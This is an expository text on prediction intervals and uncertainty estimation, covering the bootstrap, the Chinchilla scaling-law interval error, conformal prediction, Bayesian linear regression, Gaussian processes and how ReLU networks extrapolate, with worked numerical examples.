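Most models have no exact pivotal quantity, and for many the curvature of the likelihood is hard to calculate or misleading. The bootstrap, which Bradley Efron introduced in 1979, replaces these calculations with repeated fitting. One creates many artificial data sets that resemble the original, fits the model to each, and uses the spread of the estimates to measure their uncertainty.

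The simplest version of the bootstrap draws observations at random from the original data, with replacement, until the new data set is the same size. With five observations this can fail, because one resample in 625 contains the same point five times, and a single point does not determine a slope. Another version keeps the five inputs and adds randomly drawn residuals to the fitted line. The standard error of the slope is then 0.054, the same value that the curvature gives with σ²_ML, because resampling the residuals reproduces the bias of σ²_ML.

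Tian and colleagues describe a version that corrects prediction intervals, the calibration bootstrap, due to Beran (1990). For the five points it works as follows:

1. Simulate five new outcomes from the fitted line and σ_ML.
2. Fit a new line and a new noise standard deviation to them.
3. Simulate one further observation at the x of interest, again from the original fit.
4. Record how many of the new standard deviations separate this observation from the new line.

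Repeating this many times shows that, to cover 95 percent of the simulated observations, σ_ML must be multiplied by 4.5 at x = 0 and 13.7 at x = 10, instead of 1.96. In this example, these multipliers give the exact half-widths of 0.76 and 2.33, apart from simulation error, because the recorded ratio is a pivotal quantity. In general, an interval calibrated this way has a coverage error of order 1/n², compared with 1/n for the plug-in interval.

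### The Chinchilla confidence intervals

A bootstrap measures the width of the peak only if every refit reaches the maximum for its own artificial data set, as an influential paper on language models illustrates.

In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 language models to find out how to divide a fixed computing budget between the size of a model and the amount of text it trains on. One of their three methods fitted the formula

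loss = E + A/(parameters)^α + B/(tokens)^β

Here the loss measures how badly a model predicts text, and tokens are the word fragments in the training data. The exponent a = β/(α + β) determines how fast the best model size grows with the computing budget. If a is 0.5, model size and training data should grow at the same rate. Hoffmann and colleagues reported a confidence interval for a from 0.454 to 0.455. They used the results to train the model Chinchilla, and many developers adopted the scaling rule.

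Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 245 of the data points from a figure in Hoffmann and colleagues' paper and refitted the formula to 240 of them, leaving out five outliers. They estimated a at 0.513, with a standard error of 0.018 calculated from 4,000 bootstrap samples. The corresponding 80 percent confidence interval is about 0.05 wide, roughly 50 times wider than the published one. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of observations, so matching the published width would take about 2,500 times as many training runs. That is some 600,000 runs, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues had probably run fewer than 500.

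One of the original paper's lead authors later explained that the fitting program had averaged the errors over the data points instead of summing them. This made the quantity being minimized so small that the optimizer stopped before it reached the minimum. In every bootstrap refit, it again stopped early, with the parameters still close to their starting values. The estimates therefore hardly differed from one another, and the intervals were extremely narrow.

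The early stopping had also distorted the estimate. The published fit implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann and colleagues had trained Chinchilla with 20, in line with their other two methods. The corrected fit is consistent with 20. But Besiroglu and colleagues found that for models trained with 10²⁶ or more arithmetic operations, any ratio between 4 and 40 was compatible with the data.

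Sun and Xiao (2026) confirmed the correction in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures*, using a program that reads data points from figures at much higher precision. Their estimate from 115 training runs was about 0.50, with an interval about 0.045 wide. When they started each bootstrap refit from the solution for the full data set, instead of fitting it independently, they got the narrow interval again.

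### Averaging over the parameters

Instead of widening a plug-in interval afterwards, one can average the predictive distribution over all plausible parameter values, each weighted by its probability given the data. John Aitchison showed in 1975 that this gives better predictions by a standard measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is the average of

ln( true density / predicted density )

over outcomes drawn from the true distribution. It is zero when the two densities agree, and it becomes large when outcomes occur where the predicted density is very low.

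*Admissible predictive density estimation* (Brown, George and Xu, 2008) states two results from Aitchison's paper. If the true parameters come from a known prior distribution, the predictive density that averages over the posterior minimizes the expected divergence, averaged over that prior. For a Gaussian with unknown mean and known variance, averaging with a flat prior gives a lower expected divergence than the plug-in density whatever the true mean is, so this second result does not depend on the prior being right.

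The second result is easy to check for n observations of a single quantity. The plug-in density is a Gaussian with variance σ² around the sample mean, and the averaged density is a Gaussian with variance σ²(1 + 1/n) around the same point. Their expected divergences from the true density are

plug-in: 1/(2n)

averaged: ½ ln(1 + 1/n)

Since ln(1 + z) is smaller than z for every positive z, the averaged density always has the smaller expected divergence. With 100 observations the difference is very small, 0.00498 against 0.00500. *Asymptotically minimax Bayes predictive densities* (2007) shows that such a small difference is typical. For a model with p parameters, the leading term of the expected divergence is p/(2n) for both kinds of density, and they differ only in smaller terms.

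In regression, the expected divergence depends on x as well as n. If σ² is known, the same formulas apply to a prediction from the fitted line, with 1/n replaced by 1/5 + x²/10. At x = 0 this term is 0.2, and the expected divergences are 0.10 for the plug-in density and 0.09 for the averaged one. At x = 10 the term is 10.2, and the divergences are 5.1 and 1.2. The averaged density is also poor at x = 10, since five observations provide little information about what happens there. The plug-in density does much worse because it assigns almost no probability to most of the places where the observation may fall. Kuboki makes the same point more generally, that treating the estimate as the known parameter can seriously underestimate how widely the outcome varies.

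Brown and colleagues report that when a Gaussian has three or more unknown means, certain priors do better than a flat one for every value of the means. But they prove that in this problem any method that cannot be beaten in this way must average over the parameters with some prior. The plug-in density does not average over them, so it can be beaten.

### Conformal prediction

All the methods so far need a model of the noise, or at least a fitted model that is roughly right. Conformal prediction needs neither and works with any fitting method. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes its simplest form, split conformal prediction. One fits the curve to part of the data and calculates the absolute residuals on the rest, the calibration set. With m calibration points, the half-width of a 95 percent interval is the kth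 smallest of these residuals, where k is 0.95(m + 1) rounded up.

The method requires only that the calibration points and the new observation are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. The new residual is then equally likely to take any rank among the m + 1 residuals, and it is no larger than the chosen one with probability at least 95 percent. This holds even if the curve fits badly, although the residuals are then large and the intervals wide. With fewer than 19 calibration points, as in the five-point data set, the required rank is higher than m, and the only valid 95 percent interval is the whole number line.

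The guarantee applies to average coverage over all new cases, not to coverage at a given x. Barber and colleagues give the example of a doctor who predicts how much a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. Her intervals could be right for 95 percent of all patients but wrong for everyone under 25, as long as they were right for enough of the older patients.

No useful method can guarantee 95 percent coverage at every x without assumptions about the distribution. Barber and colleagues restate a result by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman that, when the inputs are continuous, any method with such a guarantee must produce intervals of infinite average length. This is because the outcomes at a particular x could behave quite differently from those at all neighboring inputs, however much data one has. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) reaches the same conclusion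 through the theory of statistical tests.

A weaker guarantee hardly helps. Suppose we require 95 percent coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least a tenth of the population. Intervals with 99.5 percent average coverage meet this requirement, because even if all the misses fell in one such subgroup, they would make up at most 5 percent of it. Barber and colleagues prove that essentially no narrower intervals can meet it.

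Outside the range of the data, even the guarantee of average coverage no longer holds, because a new case at x = 10 is not exchangeable with calibration points between −2 and 2. The basic split conformal interval has the same width everywhere, so it is as narrow at x = 10 as in the middle of the data.

Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, measured the effect on seven engineering data sets. They compared 12 methods, including conformal prediction, Bayesian methods and ensembles, each designed to cover 95 percent of cases. When the test cases came from the same distribution as the training data, the conformal methods covered at least 94.6 percent of them on every data set. They then tested the methods on cases such as concrete older than any in the training data and ships faster than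 any in it. Average coverage fell to between 40 and 75 percent for the 11 methods that always give an interval.

The twelfth method was a weighted form of conformal prediction, which gives more weight to calibration points that resemble the new cases. On the data sets that required extrapolation, it returned an infinite interval, which rules out no value, for 98 percent of the cases.

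## The Bayesian posterior and the variance of a prediction

The exact prediction interval for the five points depends on a pivotal quantity, which most models do not have. Averaging over the parameters needs only a probability distribution for them given the data. Bayesian regression starts with a distribution chosen in advance, the prior, and updates it on the data to get this distribution, the posterior. For a linear model with Gaussian noise, the calculation has a closed form, and the variance of a prediction is the sum of two terms, one from the noise and one from uncertainty about the parameters.

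### From prior to posterior

Suppose the experimenter knows from calibrating her instrument that the noise standard deviation is 0.2, so only the intercept w₀ and the slope w₁ are unknown. She gives them independent Gaussian priors, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

By Bayes' theorem, the posterior is proportional to the likelihood times the prior, so their logarithms add. The sum of squared distances from the five points to any line is 0.144 + 5(w₀ − 1)² + 10(w₁ − 0.46)². Dividing this by 2σ² = 0.08 and adding the prior's terms gives

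−ln posterior = ½[125(w₀ − 1)² + w₀²] + ½[250(w₁ − 0.46)² + w₁²] + constant

Each bracket is quadratic in a single coefficient, and completing the square gives

−ln posterior = ½ · 126(w₀ − 125/126)² + ½ · 251(w₁ − 115/251)² + constant

The intercept and slope therefore have independent Gaussian posteriors. The intercept has mean 0.992 and variance 1/126, so its standard deviation is 0.089. The slope has mean 0.458 and variance 1/251, so its standard deviation is 0.063.

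Precision is the inverse of variance. The posterior precision is the sum of the precisions from the prior and the data, which for the intercept are 1 and 125. The posterior mean averages the prior mean and the least-squares estimate, weighting each by its precision. The prior has little weight, so it moves the intercept only from 1.0 to 0.992 and the slope from 0.46 to 0.458.

The same steps work for any model that is linear in its coefficients. Let φ(x) be the vector of terms that the coefficients multiply, which is (1, x) for a line and (1, x, x²) for a quadratic. Let Φ be the matrix with one row φ(xᵢ)ᵀ for each observation, and let the prior have mean m₀ and covariance S₀. Ting derives the posterior covariance S_N and mean m_N:

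S_N⁻¹ = S₀⁻¹ + ΦᵀΦ/σ²

m_N = S_N(S₀⁻¹m₀ + Φᵀy/σ²)

For the five points, S_N is a diagonal matrix with entries 1/126 and 1/251. The off-diagonal entries are zero because the inputs average to zero. If all the inputs were positive, a steeper line with a lower intercept would fit almost as well, so the errors in the two coefficients would be correlated. Astronomers often avoid this correlation by measuring x from a point in the middle of the data.

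As the prior becomes infinitely broad, the posterior mean approaches the maximum likelihood estimate, and the variances approach σ²/5 and σ²/10, which are the squared standard errors when σ is known.

### Why the two variances add

As in the classical calculation, the error in a prediction combines fresh noise, with variance σ², and the error in the line. Given the data, the height of the line at x is φ(x)ᵀw, which has variance φ(x)ᵀS_Nφ(x). The new noise value had no part in the data that determined the posterior, so the two errors are independent and their variances add:

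predictive variance = σ² + φ(x)ᵀS_Nφ(x)

For the five points, the parameter term is 1/126 + x²/251.

| | x = 0 | x = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| mean prediction | 0.99 | 5.57 |
| noise term | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| parameter term | 0.008 | 0.406 |
| predictive variance | 0.048 | 0.446 |
| 95 percent interval | 0.56 to 1.42 | 4.26 to 6.88 |

The noise makes up 83 percent of the variance at x = 0 and 9 percent at x = 10. At x = 10 the standard deviation is 0.20 for the noise, 0.64 for the line and 0.67 for the prediction, because the variances add, not the standard deviations. A perfect instrument would therefore only reduce the prediction's standard deviation there from 0.67 to 0.64. The variance for the average outcome at x, as opposed to the next observation, is the parameter term without σ².

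The formula applies the law of total variance, with the candidate lines weighted by the posterior. Researchers still use it as a reference point. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026), for example, includes Bayesian linear regression among its baselines, with the parameter term as epistemic uncertainty and σ² as aleatoric.

### The posterior mode is still a point estimate

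Many analysts use a prior but keep only the most probable parameter values, the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. With the prior above, this is the line that minimizes

RSS(w) + λ(w₀² + w₁²)

where λ is the noise variance divided by the prior variance, here 0.04. Statisticians call this ridge regression, and machine-learning researchers call the same penalty weight decay. It discourages large coefficients, which helps when a model has many of them and few data.

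The MAP estimate is a single line, so like the maximum likelihood estimate, it leaves out uncertainty about the line. The Gaussian posterior peaks at its mean, so the MAP line, 0.992 + 0.458x, gives the right center for the predictions. But a plug-in prediction from it has variance 0.04 at every x. At x = 10, its nominal 95 percent interval runs from 5.18 to 5.97, and under the full posterior a new observation has only a 44 percent chance of falling inside. Adding a prior changes the estimate, but measuring the uncertainty around it still requires S_N.

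The mode can also misrepresent the posterior under other priors. The lasso penalty corresponds to a prior with a sharp peak at zero, and its MAP estimate often sets some coefficients to exactly zero. Ting points out that only the MAP estimate has these zeros. The posterior still spreads over nonzero values, so a zero from the lasso does not show that an input has no effect.

### When the noise variance is unknown

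The experimenter usually has to learn σ² from the same data. A common choice is then the reference prior, which is flat in the intercept and the slope and proportional to 1/σ² in the noise variance. *Introduction to Bayesian Regression*, an online textbook chapter, works through the result. Averaging over σ² as well as the line turns the Gaussian prediction into a Student t distribution with N − 2 degrees of freedom. It is centered on the least-squares line, and its squared scale is

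s²(1 + 1/N + (x − x̄)²/Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²)

where x̄ is the average input. The 95 percent interval is the same as the classical one, but the interpretation differs. The classical statement is that 95 percent of such intervals contain the new observation over many repetitions of the experiment. The Bayesian statement is that, given these data and this prior, the next observation has a 95 percent chance of falling inside.

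The chapter's example predicts body fat from waist circumference in 252 men. Under the posterior, there is a 95 percent chance that body fat rises by between 5.75 and 6.88 percentage points for every ten centimeters of waist. The estimated noise variance is 23.8. Calculated from the published figures, the variance from uncertainty about the parameters is about 0.1 at the average waist and 2.6 at the largest waist in the data, 148 centimeters. With this many men, nearly all the uncertainty in a prediction comes from variation in body fat between men with the same waist.

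With only five points, the noise variance is very uncertain, and its 95 percent interval again runs from 0.015 to 0.67. This uncertainty is epistemic as defined here, since σ² is a fixed property of the true distribution and more data would determine it. But the law of total variance includes it in the first term, the noise term, which is the average of σ² over the posterior. For the five points this average is 0.144, three times the unbiased estimate of 0.048, because the posterior has a long tail of large values. For the 500 observations with the same fitted line, it is 0.029. Most of the "aleatoric" term for the five points therefore came from uncertainty about the noise level, and it disappeared with more data. *Regression Prior Networks* (2020) uses the same split for neural networks and calls the first term "expected data uncertainty", which is a more accurate name.

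Another weakness of the posterior mode is that it depends on the scale used to express a parameter, such as σ² or ln σ² for the noise variance. For the five points, the posterior density of σ² peaks at 0.0288, which happens to be the biased maximum likelihood estimate, while the density of ln σ² peaks where σ² is 0.048. Both densities describe the same beliefs and give the same 95 percent interval for σ².

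### What the parameter term depends on

S_N depends on the inputs, the noise variance and the prior, but not on the observed outcomes. If the five outcomes had been 5, −5, 5, −5 and 5, the posterior line would be nearly flat, and every observation would lie at least 20 noise standard deviations from it. The parameter term would still be 0.008 at x = 0 and 0.406 at x = 10. This term measures how well observations at these inputs determine a line, assuming the true relationship is linear and σ is 0.2, so it cannot be used to detect that either assumption is wrong.

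If σ² is unknown and the prior is the reference prior, the outcomes affect the width of the intervals only through s². They change the width by the same factor at every x, and the ratio of the parameter term to the noise term stays at 1/5 + x²/10.

Williams, Qazaz and colleagues (1995), in *On the Relationship Between Bayesian Error Bars and the Input Data Density*, worked out how the parameter term responds to data when the noise variance is known. Their results follow from a formula for adding one observation at an input x*. Write c(x, x*) for the covariance between the heights of the line at x and x*, before the new observation. Then

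new term at x = old term at x − c(x, x*)² / (σ² + c(x*, x*))

The formula subtracts a square divided by a positive number, so the parameter term can never rise. It falls most at inputs where the height of the line is strongly correlated with its height at x*. Adding the five observations one at a time, from left to right, shows the effect:

| inputs observed so far | term at x = −2 | term at x = 0 | term at x = 10 |
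|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5.000 | 1.000 | 101.0 |
| −2 | 0.040 | 0.802 | 29.4 |
| −2, −1 | 0.037 | 0.157 | 8.40 |
| −2, −1, 0 | 0.033 | 0.032 | 2.34 |
| −2, −1, 0, 1 | 0.028 | 0.012 | 0.88 |
| −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 | 0.024 | 0.008 | 0.41 |

The observation at x = −2 fixes the height of the line there but barely constrains its slope. *Linear Models for Regression* illustrates this with lines sampled from a posterior. After one observation, the lines all pass close to the point at many different angles, but they already resemble one another after a second.

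That observation also lowers the parameter term at x = −2 from 5 to just below 0.04, the noise variance. In general, an observation at x* lowers the parameter term there from v to vσ²/(v + σ²), which is smaller than both v and σ². The predictive variance at any observed input is therefore less than 2σ².

The term can rise when σ² is unknown, because a surprising observation can raise the estimate of the noise. If a sixth reading, at x = 0, were 2.0 instead of about 1.0, s² would rise from 0.048 to 0.244. The 95 percent interval at x = 10 would then extend 4.6 to either side instead of 2.3.

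Williams and colleagues found that the parameter term is roughly inversely proportional to the data density in regions with plenty of data. The simplest case is a model that divides the inputs into bins and fits a separate constant in each. The constant in a bin with n observations is their average, so the parameter term is σ²/n if one ignores the prior. The relation is approximate for smooth basis functions. Williams and colleagues tested it with 1,000 inputs drawn from a density with two peaks, using models with 16 Gaussian, sigmoid or polynomial functions, and the inverse of the parameter term closely followed the density. A small neural network gave a similar result.

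They say the relation breaks down where data are sparse, because predictions there draw on observations from a wide range of inputs. Even where it holds, the noise is much larger than the parameter term. The relation also requires a model that can fit different regions separately, which a straight line cannot do. If half the observations were at x = −2 and half at x = 2, the parameter term for a straight line would be smallest at x = 0, where there are no data.

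Williams and colleagues point out a danger in assuming the same noise variance everywhere. Suppose one region has many observations with little scatter and another has a single observation. The many observations produce a small estimate of σ², and the predictive variance at the isolated point must be less than twice that estimate. The model is then very confident there after one observation, although there is no evidence that the noise is equally small in that region.

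### Choosing the next observation

Because the parameter term does not depend on the outcomes when σ is known, one can calculate how much an experiment will teach before running it. The entropy of a Gaussian posterior, a measure of how spread out it is, equals half the logarithm of the determinant of S_N plus a constant. A new observation at x divides that determinant by 1 + φ(x)ᵀS_Nφ(x)/σ², so the information gained about the parameters is

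½ ln(1 + parameter term/σ²)

For the five points, this is 0.09 nats at x = 0 and 1.21 nats at x = 10. A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits. A reading at x = 0 would leave the standard deviation of the slope at 0.063, and a reading at x = 10 would cut it to 0.021.

The same quantity is the mutual information between the new outcome and the parameters. Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026) note in *Position* that researchers commonly use this mutual information to measure epistemic uncertainty. In the linear model with known noise, the mutual information increases with the ratio of the two variances.

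The total predictive variance would be a poor guide to the next experiment if the noise differed between inputs. Suppose the instrument were much noisier at x = 10, with a noise variance of 4 for the new reading. The predictive variance there would be 4.4, far larger than at x = 0, but the reading would yield only 0.05 nats of information, less than a reading at x = 0.

The best place for a new reading also depends on what the experimenter wants to know. If she only needs predictions at x = 0, a new reading there lowers the parameter term from 0.0079 to 0.0066, while one at x = 10 barely changes it. In *Information-Based Objective Functions for Active Data Selection*, MacKay (1992) derives a separate criterion for each of three goals. He warns that all three assume the set of hypotheses considered is correct, and that this may be their main weakness.

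*Model-based Design for GPs*, a textbook chapter on experimental design, notes that the best design for estimating the coefficients of a linear model puts the inputs at the extremes of the region. For example, moving all five of the straight line's observations to −2 and 2 would roughly halve the variance of the estimated slope. But this design can't be used to check whether the relationship is straight, because observations at only two inputs can't reveal a curve.

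### Errors that predictions share

The predictive variance describes one new observation at a time, so it doesn't show how the errors of several predictions are related. Each observation has its own noise, but all the predictions use the same uncertain line. If the slope is too high, for example, every prediction on the right-hand side of the data is too high.

Suppose the experimenter wants to predict the average of 100 new readings at x = 10. The variance of that average is

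σ²/100 + parameter term = 0.0004 + 0.4063 = 0.4067

Averaging removes nearly all the noise but none of the parameter uncertainty, so the standard deviation of the average is 0.64, only slightly less than the 0.67 for a single reading. Treating the 100 prediction errors as independent would mean dividing the whole predictive variance by 100, which gives a standard deviation of 0.07, almost ten times too small.

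Averaging predictions over different inputs can also remove some of the parameter uncertainty. An error in the slope shifts the predictions at x = 10 and x = −10 by equal and opposite amounts, so it cancels from their average. In a linear model, the parameter term for an average of predictions is the term evaluated at the average of their φ(x), here φ(0).

The noise averages out only if it is independent between observations. In maps of forest biomass, which combine predictions for many small pixels, neighboring pixels tend to have similar residuals. *From pixels to parcels* (2024) estimated the uncertainty of average biomass for land parcels in New York State and found it important to account for this correlation. If every pair of noise values has correlation ρ, the variance of the average noise never falls below ρσ², however many pixels the average includes.

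*From Predictions to Decisions* (2021) uses a coin to show that a forecast of a single outcome can't distinguish aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. One forecaster is sure that the coin lands heads two thirds of the time, so their uncertainty about the next toss is entirely aleatoric. Another thinks the coin always lands the same way, with a two-thirds chance that this is heads, so their uncertainty is entirely epistemic. Both give the next toss a one-third chance of tails. The difference appears in their joint predictions, meaning one probability distribution for several outcomes together. For ten tails in a row, the first forecaster gives a probability of about 1 in 59,000 and the second still gives one third.

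In the linear model, the covariances contain the same information. The correlation between two new readings at the same x is the parameter term's share of the predictive variance. This share is 0.17 at x = 0 and 0.91 at x = 10.

*Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) argues on these grounds that researchers should judge how well a network represents its uncertainty by its joint predictions. Joint predictions also matter for choosing several experiments at once. A first reading at x = 10 yields 1.21 nats of information, but a second one there adds only 0.32, because the first has already reduced the uncertainty they share. Ranking inputs one at a time would miss this and could fill a batch with near-duplicates. *Pretrained Joint Predictions for Scalable Batch Bayesian Optimization of Molecular Designs* (2025) uses epistemic neural networks to choose batches of molecules.

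Aldomà and colleagues use "joint distribution" differently, to mean the distribution of an input together with its outcome. They argue that the two usual variances are both conditional on the input, and that a full account of uncertainty should also include how plausible the input is, given the training data.

### How much depends on the prior

One objection to all these calculations is that they depend on the choice of prior. The meaning of even a neutral-looking prior, such as a standard normal distribution on each coefficient, depends on the units. Suppose x is a length in centimeters, and a colleague analyzes the same five points in decimeters. His least-squares slope is 4.6 per decimeter, which is very improbable under a standard normal prior. In the original units, his prior on the slope has a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 1.

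| | prediction at x = 10 cm | predictive variance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 observations, centimeters | 5.57 | 0.446 |
| 5 observations, decimeters | 4.28 | 0.334 |
| 500 observations, centimeters | 5.60 | 0.044 |
| 500 observations, decimeters | 5.58 | 0.044 |

With five observations, the change of units moves the prediction by 1.3 and makes it look more certain. Williams and colleagues similarly criticize simple priors that treat all coefficients alike, because the effect of these priors depends on the type of basis function. They recommend starting from what the prior implies about the function. Here, the height of the line at x = 10 has a standard deviation of about 10 under the prior in centimeters and about 1.4 under the prior in decimeters. An experimenter would find it easier to judge which of these is reasonable than to pick a number for the slope.

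The usual reply is that data outweigh the prior, as the last two rows of the table show. The precision from the data grows in proportion to the number of observations, while the precision from the prior stays fixed. Haußmann and colleagues add that the model must be well specified. If it is not, the posterior still narrows, but there are no true parameter values for it to converge to.

The reply works only where the data bear on the prediction. Williams and colleagues show that if the function's value at some input has zero prior covariance with its value at every observed input, its posterior variance there equals its prior variance, however many observations there are. This hardly matters for a straight line, because observations anywhere help to determine the slope. A more flexible model can have large regions where the parameter term is determined by the analyst's prior. Analysts often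 tune the width of a prior on held-out data, but those data usually come from the same region as the training data, so they can't show whether the prior is right elsewhere.

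## What happens to the error bars far from the data

How much the error bars widen outside the data depends on the kind of function the model assumes. The table below compares three exact Bayesian calculations for the five points, all with a known noise variance of 0.04. One model is the straight line, with the same prior as before. Another is a sum of five bell-shaped bumps, one centered on each input, with a standard normal prior on each bump's height. The last is a Gaussian process, which puts a prior directly on the function instead of on coefficients.

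| parameter term | x = 0 | x = 2 | x = 3 | x = 4 | x = 10 | 95 percent interval at x = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| straight line | 0.008 | 0.024 | 0.044 | 0.072 | 0.406 | 4.26 to 6.88 |
| five bumps | 0.028 | 0.035 | 0.029 | 0.002 | 0.000 | −0.39 to 0.39 |
| Gaussian process | 0.035 | 0.037 | 0.556 | 0.973 | 1.000 | −2.00 to 2.00 |

At the five observed inputs, the three mean predictions differ by less than 0.2, the standard deviation of the noise. At x = 10, the interval from the straight line doesn't overlap either of the others.

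### Straight lines and polynomials

The straight line's parameter term grows with x², because x multiplies any error in the slope. At x = 100, the standard deviation of the line's height is 6.3, about ten times as large as at x = 10. If the relationship is straight, the error bars widen by the right amount.

The error bars widen faster for polynomials of higher degree. With flat priors, the standard deviation of the curve's height at x = 10 is 5.3 for a quadratic and 0.64 for a line. An error in the coefficient of x² is multiplied by 100 at that point, and the variance of the quadratic's height eventually grows as the fourth power of x.

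Cho, Kim and Hazlett (2024), in *Inference at the data's edge*, object that this widening is mechanical. For a straight line, the formula uses only the number of observations and the mean and spread of their inputs, so it gives the same variance at a given x whether there are many observations nearby or none.

### Localized basis functions

The bumps in the second model have the form exp(−(x − c)²/2), where c is the center. At x = 10, the nearest center is 8 units away and its bump has a height of e⁻³², or about 10⁻¹⁴. The coefficients are still uncertain, but the model multiplies them by nearly zero, so the parameter term is negligible and almost all the variance comes from the noise. As a result, the predictive variance is lowest where there are no observations. It is 0.040 at x = 10, compared with 0.068 at x = 0, in the middle of the data.

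This confidence comes from the prior, not the data. Before any observation, the prior puts the function within about 10⁻¹⁴ of zero at x = 10, and more data can only reduce the parameter term further. *Linear Models for Regression* calls this behavior generally undesirable and recommends Gaussian processes to avoid it.

The relevance vector machine, a regression method that Tipping introduced in 2001, has the same problem. It usually starts with a bump at every training input and gives each coefficient its own prior variance. It then sets these variances by maximizing the marginal likelihood, which drives many of them to zero and removes the corresponding bumps. This makes the model fast, but leaves even fewer bumps to represent uncertainty.

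Rasmussen and Quiñonero-Candela (2005), in *Healing the Relevance Vector Machine through Augmentation*, repair the error bars by adding one more bump at prediction time, centered on the new input. Far from the data, this raises the predictive variance by the prior variance of the new coefficient. Maximizing the marginal likelihood would usually set that prior variance to zero, because a bump far from every observation does not improve the fit. Rasmussen and Quiñonero-Candela therefore set it by hand to the variance of the observed outcomes, which amounts to assuming that the function may vary everywhere. For the five points this variance is 0.45, and the interval at x = 10 would widen from ±0.39 to about ±1.4.

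Rasmussen and Quiñonero-Candela tested the repair on house prices in Boston and on the movements of a simulated robot arm. On the house prices, the average negative log density of the test outcomes (lower is better) was 0.469 for the original method, 0.408 for the repaired one and 0.219 for a Gaussian process. The three methods ranked in the same order on the robot arm. However, the test cases came from the same data as the training cases, so these scores are little evidence about predictions far from the training data. The repair also needs the whole training set for every prediction, and Rasmussen and Quiñonero-Candela offer it mainly to support their explanation of the problem.

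Error bars may still fail to widen as they should far from the data, even when the basis functions grow with distance. Rasmussen and Quiñonero-Candela found this with functions of the form log(1 + distance²), and they attribute it to the finite number of basis functions. If a model has M basis functions, its values at M inputs are generally enough to determine its values everywhere. For example, a straight line is determined by its heights at two inputs.

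### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the function's values at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. The analyst specifies a prior mean, often zero, and a covariance function k(x, x′), also called a kernel, which determines how closely the values at two inputs are related. A common choice is

k(x, x′) = s² exp( −(x − x′)² / (2ℓ²) )

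where s² is the prior variance of the function at every input. The length-scale ℓ is roughly the distance over which the function can change substantially. This kernel is stationary, meaning that it depends only on the difference between the two inputs.

*Regression*, a textbook chapter on Gaussian processes, derives the mean and variance of the function at a new input x:

mean = kᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y

variance = k(x, x) − kᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k

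Here K contains the covariances between the function's values at the training inputs, and k contains the covariances between those values and the function's value at x. The variance is the prior variance minus the reduction due to the observations. As in Bayesian linear regression with known noise, it depends on the inputs but not on the outcomes.

The Gaussian process in the table has a prior variance of 1 and a length-scale of 1. At x = 10, the largest entry of k is the covariance with the observation at x = 2, which is e⁻³². The terms that involve the data are therefore practically zero, so the mean returns to its prior value of 0 and the variance to its prior value of 1. Adding the noise variance gives a predictive variance of 1.04 and a 95 percent interval from −2.00 to 2.00, practically the same as the prediction without any data.

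Predictions return to the prior quickly. The mean falls from 1.90 at x = 2 to 1.31 at x = 3 and 0.31 at x = 4, even though the observations were still rising at the edge of the data. Williams and colleagues show that an observation lowers the variance only over a distance set by the length-scale of the prior covariance. Here, the variance is back to 97 percent of its prior value only two units beyond the last observation.

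A Gaussian process with this kernel is equivalent to a model with infinitely many bumps, spread evenly over the whole number line. This explains the difference between the last two rows of the table. Unlike the five-bump model, the Gaussian process has bumps around x = 10, and their coefficients keep their prior variance because no observation affects them.

The prior mean affects the prediction as much as the prior variance does. If the experimenter subtracted the average outcome of 1.0 from the data and added it back to the prediction, the interval at x = 10 would keep its width but shift to between −1.00 and 3.00.

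The length-scale also affects how the model divides the observed scatter between function and noise. *Regression* illustrates this with simulated data that have a true length-scale of 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1. Fixing the length-scale at 0.3 and fitting the other settings reduced the estimated noise to 0.00005, because a function that varies so quickly can follow nearly every point. With a length-scale of 3, the estimate rose to 0.89. The marginal likelihood was clearly higher for the true settings than for either alternative. It can distinguish them because the observations show how quickly the function varies within the range of the data.

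Other kernels extrapolate differently. A Gaussian process with the kernel 1 + xx′ is exactly the Bayesian straight line in the first row of the table.

### Neural networks with ReLU units

Many neural networks are built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which output max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of the unit's inputs plus a constant. Each unit's output is zero on one side of a kink and linear on the other, so a network with finitely many units is piecewise linear. Far enough out in any direction, there are no more kinks and the network's output follows a straight line.

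Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that the predictions of ReLU networks usually become nearly linear almost immediately outside the training data, along directions leading away from the origin. Straight lines fitted to the predictions there explained more than 99 percent of the variance. Xu and colleagues also proved that the slope of a very wide network with one hidden layer converges to a constant along each such direction, at a rate inversely proportional to the distance from the origin.

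In experiments by Xu and colleagues, ReLU networks failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. They extrapolated linear functions well, but only if the training inputs covered every direction from the origin. If some input features were always positive in training, or one never varied, the errors were much larger even though the true function was linear. Xu and colleagues connect this to missing combinations of features, as in a collection of photographs where camels appear only in deserts.

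Suppose we train several networks on the same data and measure epistemic uncertainty by how much their predictions differ. If two networks extrapolate with different slopes, their predictions move apart in proportion to the distance from the data, much like the two lines with slopes 0.40 and 0.52. But if all the networks extrapolate with nearly the same slope, their predictions will stay close far from the data whether or not that slope is right. We can't tell from the training data whether the spread of the slopes matches the actual error.

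Other activation functions give other patterns. A tanh unit levels off at −1 or 1, so the predictions of tanh networks level off too, as does the disagreement between them. A single GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, flattens out on one side and grows on the other, but *Exactness at Inference* (2026) reports a GELU network that diverged on both sides.

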